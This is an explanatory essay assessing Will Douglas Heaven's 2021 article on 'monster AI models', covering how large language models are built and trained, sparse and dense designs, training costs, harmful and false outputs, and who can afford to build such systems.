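# Will Douglas Heaven's 2021 article on "monster AI models" and how its claims have held up

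## What the article says and why it was written

MIT Technology Review published Will Douglas Heaven's short article "2021 was the year of monster AI models" on 21 December 2021. Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for artificial intelligence and a computer scientist by training, looks back on a year in which companies and research institutes on three continents built language models larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He asks how large such models will get and what the drawbacks will be.

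### Language models, parameters and training

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Models used this way are called "autoregressive" (InfoQ, 2022). GPT-3 is a model of this kind.

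Inside the model is a neural network, which is a very long chain of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. Most of the numbers that it multiplies by are its parameters. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training fixes this by trial and correction: a program feeds the network a stretch of real text, checks what probability it gave to the token that actually came next, computes a penalty, and then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The usual penalty is a logarithm:

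penalty = −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Nobody programs grammar or geography into the model, but if either helps to lower the penalty, some trace of it ends up in the parameters, usually in a form that nobody can read.

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, which largely determines how much computation training takes. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ operations.

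### Why GPT-3 made size the thing to compete on

Parameter counts were already climbing before GPT-3. *Trillions of Parameters*, an end-of-2021 review from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the growth from BERT in 2018, with 110 million parameters, through GPT-2 with 1.5 billion and Microsoft's Turing-NLG with 17 billion, to GPT-3. GPT-3 had nearly 1,600 times as many parameters as BERT, which came out about two years earlier.

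GPT-3 impressed people because it did things that OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do. Its size alone would not have impressed many of them. *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021) reported on a workshop at which researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed the model. GPT-3 could, for instance, translate from English to French after seeing few or no examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. On some tasks it beat models trained specifically for them, though on others it fell short.

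The examples go into the model's input, and the model itself does not change. A user types a few English sentences with their French translations, often fewer than ten, then one more English sentence, and lets the model continue the pattern. Until then, developers had normally collected a large set of labelled examples for each task and trained the model further on them. Now a single model could switch tasks given only a short prompt, and OpenAI planned to sell access to it by subscription.

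GPT-3's design was also close to GPT-2's. Both are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and OpenAI had changed little apart from the scale. Scale therefore seemed the obvious explanation for the change in abilities.

"Scale" here covers parameters, data and computing power, which all grew together. The participants in Lynch's account were surprised that such behaviour could emerge from simply scaling up data and computing resources, while headlines focused on the number of parameters. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 cannot show which mattered most, because OpenAI increased all of them at once. Laboratories that wanted to repeat the success had to guess, and in 2021 most guessed parameters.

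### The argument

Heaven starts from this suspicion and treats it as more or less confirmed. His strongest support comes from Jared Kaplan, one of GPT-3's designers, who had also led early work on scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as it grows. John P. Desmond, editor of the newsletter AI in Business, retells much of the article in *Large Language Models are Increasing in Size, With No End in Sight* and quotes what Kaplan said on a panel in December at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference: "We thought we needed a new idea, but we got there just by scale."

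Heaven calls Kaplan a researcher at OpenAI. Kaplan worked on GPT-3 there, but the label was out of date by December 2021 because he had co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals, earlier that year. This slightly affects how to read the quotation, since Kaplan was not promoting his employer's product. He still had a stake in scaling, because he had built his reputation on it and his new company was betting on it too.

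If Desmond has reported it faithfully, MIT Technology Review wrongly stated that GPT-3 has ten times as many parameters as GPT-2. The true ratio is about 117. OpenAI did advertise a tenfold increase, but over any previous "non-sparse" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, according to AIwire's *DeepMind Experimenting with Its Nascent Gopher 280 Billion Parameter Language Model* (2021). Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, fits that description. The mistake is easy to make, and it makes scaling look more effective than it was. Readers would think a tenfold increase had produced all the new abilities, when the increase over GPT-2 was more than ten times larger than that.

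The article then moves from GPT-3 to its imitators. Andrey Kurenkov, in Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, had already counted half a dozen or so models released over the course of 2021 that were at least as big as GPT-3. Desmond, drawing on Heaven, lists eight, with between 178 billion and 1.75 trillion parameters. A blog post by two Microsoft researchers shows the mood among the builders. They saw better performance coming from ever larger models "with seemingly no end in sight". They were announcing a model that Microsoft had built with Nvidia. Microsoft rents out computing power and Nvidia makes the chips, so neither was neutral about whether the world needed larger models. The researchers were also describing a trend up to that point, and "seemingly" leaves open whether it would continue.

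Heaven is much less enthusiastic about these models than the people he quotes. In his sharpest passage, which Daniel Pereira reproduces in OODA Loop's *The Current AI Innovation Hype Cycle* (2022), Heaven describes large language models as "prestige projects that showcase a company's technical prowess". He writes that few of the new ones move research forward beyond "repeating the demonstration that scaling up gets good results". *Trillions of Parameters* similarly says that companies were adding parameters for performance, but also "to flex their muscles".

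This claim is stronger than it may look, because it accepts that scaling works. Heaven objects that by the fifth or sixth repetition, showing that bigger models do better teaches researchers very little. A fair reply is that one success at 175 billion parameters could have been a fluke, or the last gain before a plateau, and nobody could find out without building a larger model. Replication by separate teams, in other languages, also has some scientific value. These arguments are stronger for the first few models than for the later ones, and strongest for teams that varied something besides size.

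*GPT 3 and Monster AI Models*, an undated Analytics Insight article credited only to "Market Trends", repeats Heaven's "prestige projects" passage word for word without naming him, then describes what it calls "a handful of innovations". Two Google models used only a fraction of their parameters for each prediction, which saves computing power, and a Chinese model drew on a structured database of facts, which made it cheaper to train. This description is probably Heaven's too, since it directly follows his sentences. If so, he had noticed that the interesting work of 2021 was on getting more out of each operation.

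Heaven also explains why the projects were prestigious. He calls training a model with more than 100 billion parameters "a complex plumbing problem". The model is far too large for one chip, so engineers must connect and synchronise hundreds of graphics processors, split the training data into chunks, and deliver each chunk to the right processor in the right order at the right time. This qualifies Kaplan's "just by scale". GPT-3 involved no new theory of language, but it took a great deal of engineering, and few organisations had the people or the machines to do it.

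Finally, Heaven argues that the new models inherited GPT-3's faults. He quotes an admission by GPT-3's makers that "Internet-trained models have internet-scale biases." Training penalizes a model only for failing to predict the text that people actually wrote, so where people wrote abuse, the model learns to predict abuse. Adding parameters improves the predictions but doesn't change what the model is trained to predict. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru had been making related points for some time, and the volunteer project BigScience had set out to build a large model more carefully. Desmond's information on BigScience comes from another MIT Technology Review article.

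Heaven argues explicitly that scale produced the gains and that most of the year's models merely showed this again. He restates the problem of bias more than he develops it. His opening question is partly about cost, and he answers some of it in the passage on plumbing. At most, he implies a concentration of power by listing the models' builders, most of which were very large companies or state-supported institutes. Pereira quotes a sentence about large models being out of reach for "all but the richest organizations", but he footnotes it separately from the "prestige projects" passage, so it should not count as part of Heaven's article. The geopolitical reading came from others. Nine days after Heaven's article appeared, Bashir (2021) borrowed its phrase about monster models for *GPT-3, Foundation Models, and AI Nationalism*, an essay on what the models meant for relations between states.

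### Heaven on GPT-3 in July 2020

Heaven had already written coolly about GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI described the model in a research paper that May and began letting selected outsiders try it in July. *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (Heaven, 2020) covered the excitement that followed.

Heaven means the first half of that title sincerely. He describes how the artist Mario Klingemann gave the model a title, the name Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and got back a short story in Jerome's style. He also describes how the developer Sharif Shameem got it to produce web-page layouts from plain requests, including one for a button that looks like a watermelon. A year and a half before the article on monster models, Heaven had already concluded that "with language models, size really does matter."

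Heaven supports the second half of the title with several observations. GPT-3 made absurd mistakes that showed a lack of common sense, and its successes read to him like cut-and-paste jobs. It was also prone to racist and sexist output, which further training had helped to limit in GPT-2. His explanation was that the model glued together snippets from the internet like "a vast, eclectic scrapbook", and that its versatility came from "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts". Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder, was saying that the hype had gone too far.

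In both articles, Heaven accepts that increasing a model's size brings large gains but refuses to treat them as a deeper kind of progress. Between 2020 and the end of 2021, his scepticism shifted from the model itself to the laboratories, which had seen one success and set about copying it at greater expense.

His earlier scepticism was the riskier of the two. The subtitle of the 2020 article states that GPT-3 "won't bring us closer to true intelligence". Participants in the workshop that Lynch reported on agreed that GPT-3 was edging closer to general intelligence, in the sense that it could do many different things, while a chess program can only play chess. This disagreement is partly about words, since Heaven didn't mean breadth by "true", but it is also partly real. Some participants held that GPT-3 lacked goals and any grasp of cause and effect. Others doubted that a model needs to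 understand a task to do it well, and pointed to a man who had won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French.

Heaven's comparison of GPT-3 to a scrapbook is the weakest part of his case, and his own examples count against it. The internet probably had no ready-made answer to a request for a watermelon-shaped button, so the model must at least have combined what it had stored to suit the request. Heaven did concede that what goes on inside GPT-3 "isn't clear".

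It was still unclear several years later. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) opens with an experiment by Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards at OpenAI, who wanted to know how many example sums a language model needs before it can add any two numbers. At first their models memorised the sums in the training data and failed on new ones, as you would expect if a model only stored its training data like a scrapbook. Then Burda and Edwards accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours, and those models learned to add.

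## The models built in 2021 and what their sizes mean

The models that Heaven groups as monsters work quite differently from one another, and their parameter counts do not all measure the same thing. The table covers ten of them, with most figures taken from their builders' papers. Heaven names at least the eight that Desmond lists.

| Model | Builder | Country | Month in 2021 | Parameters | Type | Training tokens, or size of text collection | On Desmond's list |
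|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | Google | US | January | 1.6 trillion | sparse | 745 GB | yes |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | China | April | 207 billion | dense | 1.1 TB | yes |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | May | 204 billion announced, 82 billion in the paper | dense | 300 billion tokens (82-billion model) | yes |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | China | June | 1.75 trillion | sparse | – | yes |
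| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Israel | August | 178 billion | dense | – | yes |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | US | October | 530 billion | dense | 270 billion tokens | yes |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | October | 245 billion | dense | 5 TB | no |
| PCL-Baidu Wenxin (ERNIE 3.0 Titan) | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | December | 260 billion | dense | – | no |
| Gopher | DeepMind | UK | December | 280 billion | dense | 10.5 TB | yes |
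| GLaM | Google | US | December | 1.2 trillion | sparse | 600 billion tokens | yes |

A dash does not mean the builder kept the figure secret. Heaven probably also names Wenxin, as the Chinese model with a structured database of facts, since the cloud-computing company immers.cloud says Baidu uses such databases to train its ERNIE models. The 260 billion figure also comes from immers.cloud.

Desmond's account of the article contains other mistakes besides the one about GPT-2. He gives Switch Transformer one trillion parameters, but Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) put the number at 1.571 trillion in *Switch Transformers*. His figure makes the model look smaller than Google's GLaM, which has 1.2 trillion. Desmond also calls AI21 Labs a US startup and says it released Jurassic-1 in September. The company is Israeli, as Last Week in AI reported, and it released the model in August. These mistakes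 could be Heaven's or Desmond's.

### Dense and sparse models

A transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model every token goes through the same feed-forward network. In a sparse model of the mixture-of-experts kind, designers put many alternative networks side by side, call them experts, and add a small router that picks which of them will process a given token. The router assigns each expert i a probability pᵢ(x), where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, and keeps only the highest one or two. The layer's output is then

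y = Σ pᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts only,

where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes. The other experts do no work on that token.

The experts have no assigned subjects and learn together with the router. The router may send nearly every token to a few experts and leave the rest untrained, so Fedus and colleagues add a small penalty that is lowest when tokens are spread evenly. They also cap the number of tokens each expert can take at once. Tokens over the cap, typically fewer than 1%, skip the experts in that layer.

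GLaM shows what this does to a parameter count. It has 64 experts in every other layer and uses two of them per token. Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *GLaM*, give it 1.2 trillion parameters in total, of which 96.6 billion, or 8%, are active for any one token. Two experts out of 64 would be only 3%. The difference comes from the parts that every token uses, and simple arithmetic separates them. If S is the shared part and E is one expert's share across all layers, both in billions, then

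S + 64E = 1,200 and S + 2E = 96.6,

so E is about 18 billion and S about 61 billion. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token. By this measure GLaM is the smaller model, and it needs about 180 billion operations to process a token where GPT-3 needs 350 billion.

GLaM nevertheless beat GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks, scoring 62.7 against 56.9 with no examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues also report that training it took a third of the electricity. Most of that saving must have come from newer chips and better software, because GLaM trained on twice as many tokens at half the operations per token, making the total number of operations almost the same. The benefit of sparsity is clearer earlier in the run. After 280 billion tokens, GLaM had used roughly half of GPT-3's operations and already matched or slightly passed its scores. The two models also learned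 from different text, so the fairest comparison is with dense models that Google trained on GLaM's data. At similar computation per token, the sparse models did better, at least at the larger sizes.

Switch Transformer is a more extreme case. Its largest version has 2,048 experts per layer and uses one per token. Du and colleagues put its active parameters at about 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. Megatron-Turing NLG has a third as many parameters in total but applies about 350 times as many to each token.

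Ranking the models by active parameters does not work properly either. Fedus and colleagues also trained a smaller version, with 395 billion parameters, that does seven to ten times as much computation per token as the larger one (their table implies seven, and their text says ten). After further training on a reading-comprehension test, the smaller version scored 89.6 and the larger one, with four times as many parameters, scored 87.7, so computation evidently mattered a lot on that test. Total size seems to help more on trivia questions, which require a model to have stored the answer. With one example in the prompt, GLaM got 75.8% right and GPT-3 got 68.0%, although GLaM has fewer active parameters.

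This makes Wu Dao 2.0 hard to compare with the other models. The Beijing Academy of AI announced a total of 1.75 trillion parameters, which both Desmond and *Trillions of Parameters* repeat. The academy used FastMoE, software for training mixture-of-experts models, so the total presumably includes many parameters that are inactive on any given token. Desmond does not give the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens or any test results. The active count could be close to Switch Transformer's or close to GLaM's, which differ by a factor of more than sixty. The total shows little more than that Wu Dao 2.0 had the most parameters of any model in the table.

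### The Chinese and Korean models

About 93% of GPT-3's training text was English, which gave laboratories elsewhere a practical reason to build their own models. Huawei's team first had to build a large enough collection of Chinese text, because the biggest ones they knew of held about 300 gigabytes. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) describe in *PanGu-α* how they filtered 80 terabytes of raw material down to 1.1 terabytes. They removed advertisements, duplicates and low-quality pages, along with any web document containing more than three of 724 "sensitive" words. They trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend processors rather than on Nvidia's chips.

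Zeng and colleagues trained models of three sizes but ran their broad set of few-shot tests only on the smaller two, with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. The results improved with size, but they give little direct evidence about the 200-billion-parameter model that made the news. Five months later, Naver's researchers still described that model's training as ongoing.

Naver's model has a similar gap. The company announced HyperCLOVA with 204 billion parameters, but *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes versions with up to 82 billion. The paper is still one of the better answers to Heaven's complaint that the year's models only repeated a known result. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text by character count, and it poses a tokenization problem that English does not. Korean attaches particles and endings to its words,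 and GPT-3's tokenizer starts from bytes, with each Korean character taking three. Naver's team first used a separate program to split words into their meaningful parts, and found that this improved results on downstream tasks.

Kim and colleagues also tested models at sizes that OpenAI had not analysed closely, between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Scores for answering questions about a Korean passage rose with each increase in size, from 23.9 for a model with 137 million parameters to 84.9 for the one with 82 billion. Translation from Korean into English also improved, but only to 10.4, compared with 40.3 for an ordinary translation model. The researchers suspected that their training data held too little English, which greater size did not make up for.

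Inspur's *Yuan 1.0* (2021) describes a model closer to what Heaven had in mind. The paper presents it as the largest "singleton" language model, meaning one that is not a mixture of experts, trained on 2,128 graphics processors and 5 terabytes of Chinese text. It held that record only briefly, because Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model more than twice as large in the same month.

Baidu had deployed Wenxin in its search engine, news feed and smart speakers, at least partly by shrinking it. Synced (2021) reported that a compressed version was 0.02% of the original size and performed comparably. If the original had 260 billion parameters, the compressed version had about 52 million, fewer than BERT. It almost certainly did not match the large model on every task, but it may not have needed to for a fixed job inside a search engine.

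### How engineers trained a model that fits on no chip

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for the plumbing that Heaven mentions. Training the model takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter. Six hold the parameter itself, in a short form for fast calculation and a longer one for accuracy. Another six hold the correction that training computes for it, and eight hold running averages that help to set the size of each correction. For 530 billion parameters, that comes to 10.6 terabytes. Nvidia's A100 chip had 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing these values alone would take 133 chips.

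The engineers divided the job in three ways at once. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits the matrices inside each layer among the eight chips in a server. Each chip multiplies by its own eighth of a matrix, and the chips then combine their results. They have to exchange data within every layer, so this works well only over the very fast links inside a single server.

Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers. The model has 105 layers, which the engineers divided into 35 stages of three, with each stage on a different server. The first server runs its three layers and hands the result to the second, as on an assembly line. Much less data has to travel this way, but servers sit idle while the line fills up and again while it empties. To keep them busy, the software cuts each batch of training text into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another. With m micro-batches and p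 stages, the share of the ideal speed is

m / (m + p − 1).

With 35 stages, a single micro-batch would keep each stage busy about 3% of the time, while 140 micro-batches raise that to 80%. Micro-batches also save memory. Running the whole batch at once would have required 16.9 terabytes for intermediate results, while running one sequence at a time lowers the peak to 8.8 gigabytes.

One complete copy of the model runs on 280 chips, eight for each of its 35 stages. Data parallelism adds more copies, each of which processes a different part of the batch. After every step, the copies pool their corrections so that they stay identical. A full batch was 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or nearly four million tokens.

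Smith and colleagues timed this on 280, 350 and 420 servers, which hold eight, ten and twelve copies of the model. A step took 60.1 seconds on 280 servers and 44.4 on 420, so 50% more chips cut the time by 26%. Perfect scaling would have cut it by a third. Part of the loss follows from the formula. With twelve copies sharing the batch, each gets 160 sequences instead of 240, and if each sequence is one micro-batch, pipeline efficiency falls from about 88% to 82%. A larger batch would help, but beyond some point it makes the trained model worse. At best, each chip ran at 126 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak.

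Training on 270 billion tokens takes roughly 69,000 steps, or five to seven weeks at these speeds without interruptions. The model is three times the size of GPT-3 but was trained on slightly fewer tokens.

### RETRO, a small model with a large database

On the day DeepMind announced Gopher, it also announced a smaller language model, RETRO (Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer), with about 7 billion parameters. Fortune (2021) covered Gopher. Heaven's report in MIT Technology Review, dated 8 December 2021, was about RETRO and ran under the headline "DeepMind says its new language model can beat others 25 times its size".

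More parameters help a model in two ways, by adding computation and by giving it room to memorise training text. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) try to separate these two effects by moving much of the memorising into a database. They split the database's text into chunks of 64 tokens. An existing BERT model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, and similar passages get similar lists. The database stores each list with its chunk and the 64 tokens that followed the chunk in the original document.

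RETRO also works in chunks of 64 tokens. When it finishes a chunk C, the software looks for the stored chunks with the smallest distance

d(C, N) = ‖BERT(C) − BERT(N)‖²

and fetches them together with their continuations. An approximate search through 2 trillion tokens takes about 10 milliseconds. A small second network, the encoder, then turns the fetched passages into a form that the main network can use. It handles each passage separately because, as *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) explains, the cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length.

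The main network reads these passages through chunked cross-attention, extra steps placed in every third layer from the sixth onwards. Ordinary attention looks back over the text so far, and cross-attention looks at a different text. In its simplest form it computes

CA(h, Y) = softmax(YKQᵀh) YV,

where h represents the current position, Y holds the encoded passages with one row per token, and K, Q and V are matrices of learned parameters. The first part compares the current position with every token in the passages and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The second part uses the weights to take an average, so the most relevant tokens contribute most. "Chunked" means that while RETRO writes one chunk, it attends to the passages fetched for the chunk before. It could not use passages fetched for the current chunk, because the search needs a finished chunk to work from. The first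 chunk therefore gets no help at all.

Borgeaud and colleagues give an example with a prompt about beavers. The text stays on beavers when retrieval is switched on, but soon drifts to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos without it.

The "25 times" figure is based on how well RETRO predicts text from the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages, code and other writing. The researchers compared it with the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 and with Gopher. RETRO did better than both on most parts of the Pile, though it did worse than Jurassic-1 on mathematics problems and technical chat logs. The researchers did not compare it with GPT-3, reasoning that Jurassic-1 and Gopher had already outperformed GPT-3 on almost every part. The comparison does not test whether RETRO can follow instructions or solve problems as well as a model 25 times larger. A cleaner comparison is with DeepMind's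 own models without retrieval, over which RETRO's gain was about what a tenfold increase in parameters would bring.

RETRO's database may also contain the text used to test it. On a set of Wikipedia articles, RETRO's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 19.0 when it searched only Wikipedia and 3.9 when it searched the full collection. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute part of that drop to copies of the test articles that their filters had missed. Retrieval still helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with anything similar in the training data, so copying cannot explain all of the improvement.

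RETRO's parameter count also excludes its database, whose index takes up 93 terabytes for the full collection. The database's owner can add or delete text without retraining the model. Retrieval also helped with factual questions. After further training, RETRO answered 45.5% of a standard set correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval. Other systems that looked up passages had already scored above 50%.

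## Cost, harmful text and who could build such models

OpenAI never published what it paid to train GPT-3. The usual figure, about $4.6 million, comes from Lambda, a company that rents out graphics processors. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) made a rougher estimate from Google's cloud prices. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, each equal to a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second. At about $450 each, the total was roughly $1.65 million. This estimate assumes the chips always run at full speed. Megatron-Turing NLG's chips reached about 40% of their peak speed, and at that rate training GPT-3 would have cost just over $4 million. Lohn and Musser thought Lambda's figure was probably more accurate than their own.

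### The forecast of January 2022

Lohn and Musser, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wanted to know how long laboratories could keep buying more computation. They started from an OpenAI finding that the compute used to train the most demanding models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. By the end of 2021 this trend called for a model of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. If t is the number of months after that and prices stay the same, the largest training run costs

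cost(t) = $450 million × 2^(t / 3.4).

The curve passes the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, in May 2023, and the gross domestic product of the United States in June 2026. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every four years, the second date moves only to November 2026, because the total saving by then offsets little more than one doubling of the curve. Chip supply set a similar limit. By the end of 2025, a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

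Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have broken, which it had. The table compares the trend with four models. Megatron-Turing NLG's compute is calculated from its numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the last two estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing power and money go into AI.

| Model | Date | Petaflops-days used | Trend for that date | Trend divided by actual |
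|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | mid-2020 | 3,640 | 20,000 | 5 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 10,000 | 600,000 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 240,000 | 19 million | 80 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.8 million | 5.6 billion | 1,000 |

They inferred from the break that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. This prediction has held up less well, because exponential growth that can't continue at one rate may still continue at a slower one. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. That is less than half the old rate of between eleven- and twelvefold a year, but Grok 4 still used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

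Their forecast for GPT-4 held up surprisingly well, partly by luck. They imagined a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, and estimated that training it would take 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. Meyer (2024) reports in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* that Sam Altman later put the cost at "more than" $100 million. The compute was about half the forecast, but outside reports gave GPT-4 only 1 to 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI evidently used several times more compute per parameter than the forecast assumed, in line with the shift towards more training text that DeepMind's Chinchilla prompted in 2022.

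### One run, all the experiments, and the price of catching up

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million to train. It calculated this in two ways. One multiplies an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The other adds the cost of electricity to a share of the chips' cost, based on how much of their useful life the training used. The two results agree, but this adds only limited support because both use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from xAI's often vague public statements.

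Grok 4's training run was large, but it used only a tiny part of the world's AI computing supply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts global capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The training would have occupied all of them for about 14 hours.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models, so outsiders have less information about the strongest models of 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected costs to rise faster. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, with perhaps a $10 billion model by 2025. Epoch AI found that training costs were growing 2.4 times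 a year, a rate that would bring the first billion-dollar run by 2027.

These figures cover only the final run, which produces the released model. Before it, a laboratory also pays for small-scale trials, failed ideas and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth of that going to final runs. At that ratio, a laboratory that budgeted only for the cost of GPT-4.5's final run would have had about a tenth of the money it needed to build a rival. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances before going public, spent far less in total, but final runs were still a minority of their spending, at about 23% and 12%.

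Matching the performance of an older model has become much cheaper. Willison (2026) relays a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a model that scored higher on a set of 22 tests in three hours, for about $73. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, about as fast as the cost of the largest training runs has been rising. The answer to Heaven's question about cost therefore depends on the model. The cost of training a leading model rose about a hundredfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4, but a hobbyist can now afford to match GPT-2.

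### What models learn from the web

Cheaper training does not by itself change what a model learns. GPT-3's makers supported their remark about "internet-scale biases" with measurements. They gave the model the beginnings of sentences about 388 occupations, and for 83% of the occupations it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than a word for a woman.

The best-known argument that size makes this worse is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. It begins with who writes the text on the web. OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey two thirds of Reddit's American users were men and nearly as many were under 30. Collecting more text from such places doesn't add the people who are missing. Crude filters can widen the gap, since a list of banned sexual words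 also removes pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives. Huawei's list of "sensitive" words for PanGu-α carries a similar risk. Once a collection is large enough, nobody can check or even describe its contents.

The "parrot" of the title is a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may mistake a fluently written slur or falsehood for someone's considered opinion. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors wanted developers to collect only as much text as they had the budget to document.

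In late 2020 Google's managers told Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set conditions for doing so and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google didn't meet them. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, but Gebru calls it a firing. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored newer work on reducing energy use and bias. Whether or not he was right, Google was building very large models while deciding whether its own staff could publish criticism of them.

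Tests from 2021 support part of the argument. DeepMind found that larger versions of Gopher continued toxic prompts with more toxic text, but without a toxic prompt, toxicity was low and did not increase with size. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, posed 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The best model answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. This is unsurprising, because a model that better predicts what people write is also better at repeating their mistakes, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

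Developers have since greatly reduced openly abusive output, mostly by training models further after they have learned to predict text. The underlying associations are harder to remove. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same statements in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. When asked directly about Black people, they were mostly complimentary. Open abuse can also return quickly, as it did in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI changed its instructions.

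False statements have been harder to reduce than slurs, partly because developers reward models for guessing. OpenAI made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which compared two of the company's small models on short factual questions. The older one got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one was about as accurate, with 22% right, but got only 26% wrong because it declined about half the time. Errors were still common in popular assistants that year. Journalists in 18 countries checked some 3,000 of their answers about the news for the European Broadcasting Union, and found significant problems in 45% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Those assistants could search the web, so the errors often came from mishandling sources rather than from faulty recall.

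Bender and Gebru were therefore right that training on more web text would not make a model's output less harmful. They gave less weight to the possibility that developers could change the output later without removing harmful text from the training data. Developers have largely done this, with uneven results.

### Who can train a model and who can use one

Training is a fixed cost that a company pays before it has any customers. Copying the trained model then costs almost nothing, so the company with the most customers can afford the most training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by more than a hundred Stanford researchers, warned that this would leave universities dependent on a few companies, and that many products built on one model would share its faults. Lohn and Musser feared an oligopoly for similar reasons and wanted owners to give vetted researchers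 access. They conceded that a few trusted owners might find it easier to prevent misuse.

The figures since then mostly support the worry. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies made 87 and universities, working alone, made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 in total. Epoch AI picks the models for this list by hand, and the list only counts who builds them, so a university that invents a method without training a famous model won't appear in it.

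Building such models has become even less affordable for most organisations. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That includes the cost of serving customers, but revenue from those customers is part of how OpenAI and Anthropic pay for experiments. A large data centre with a power capacity of one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

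Ownership of the chips is somewhat less concentrated than this suggests. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the total, and OpenAI only 10% to 15%. A newcomer with money can rent what it needs, and Anthropic trains largely on other companies' machines.

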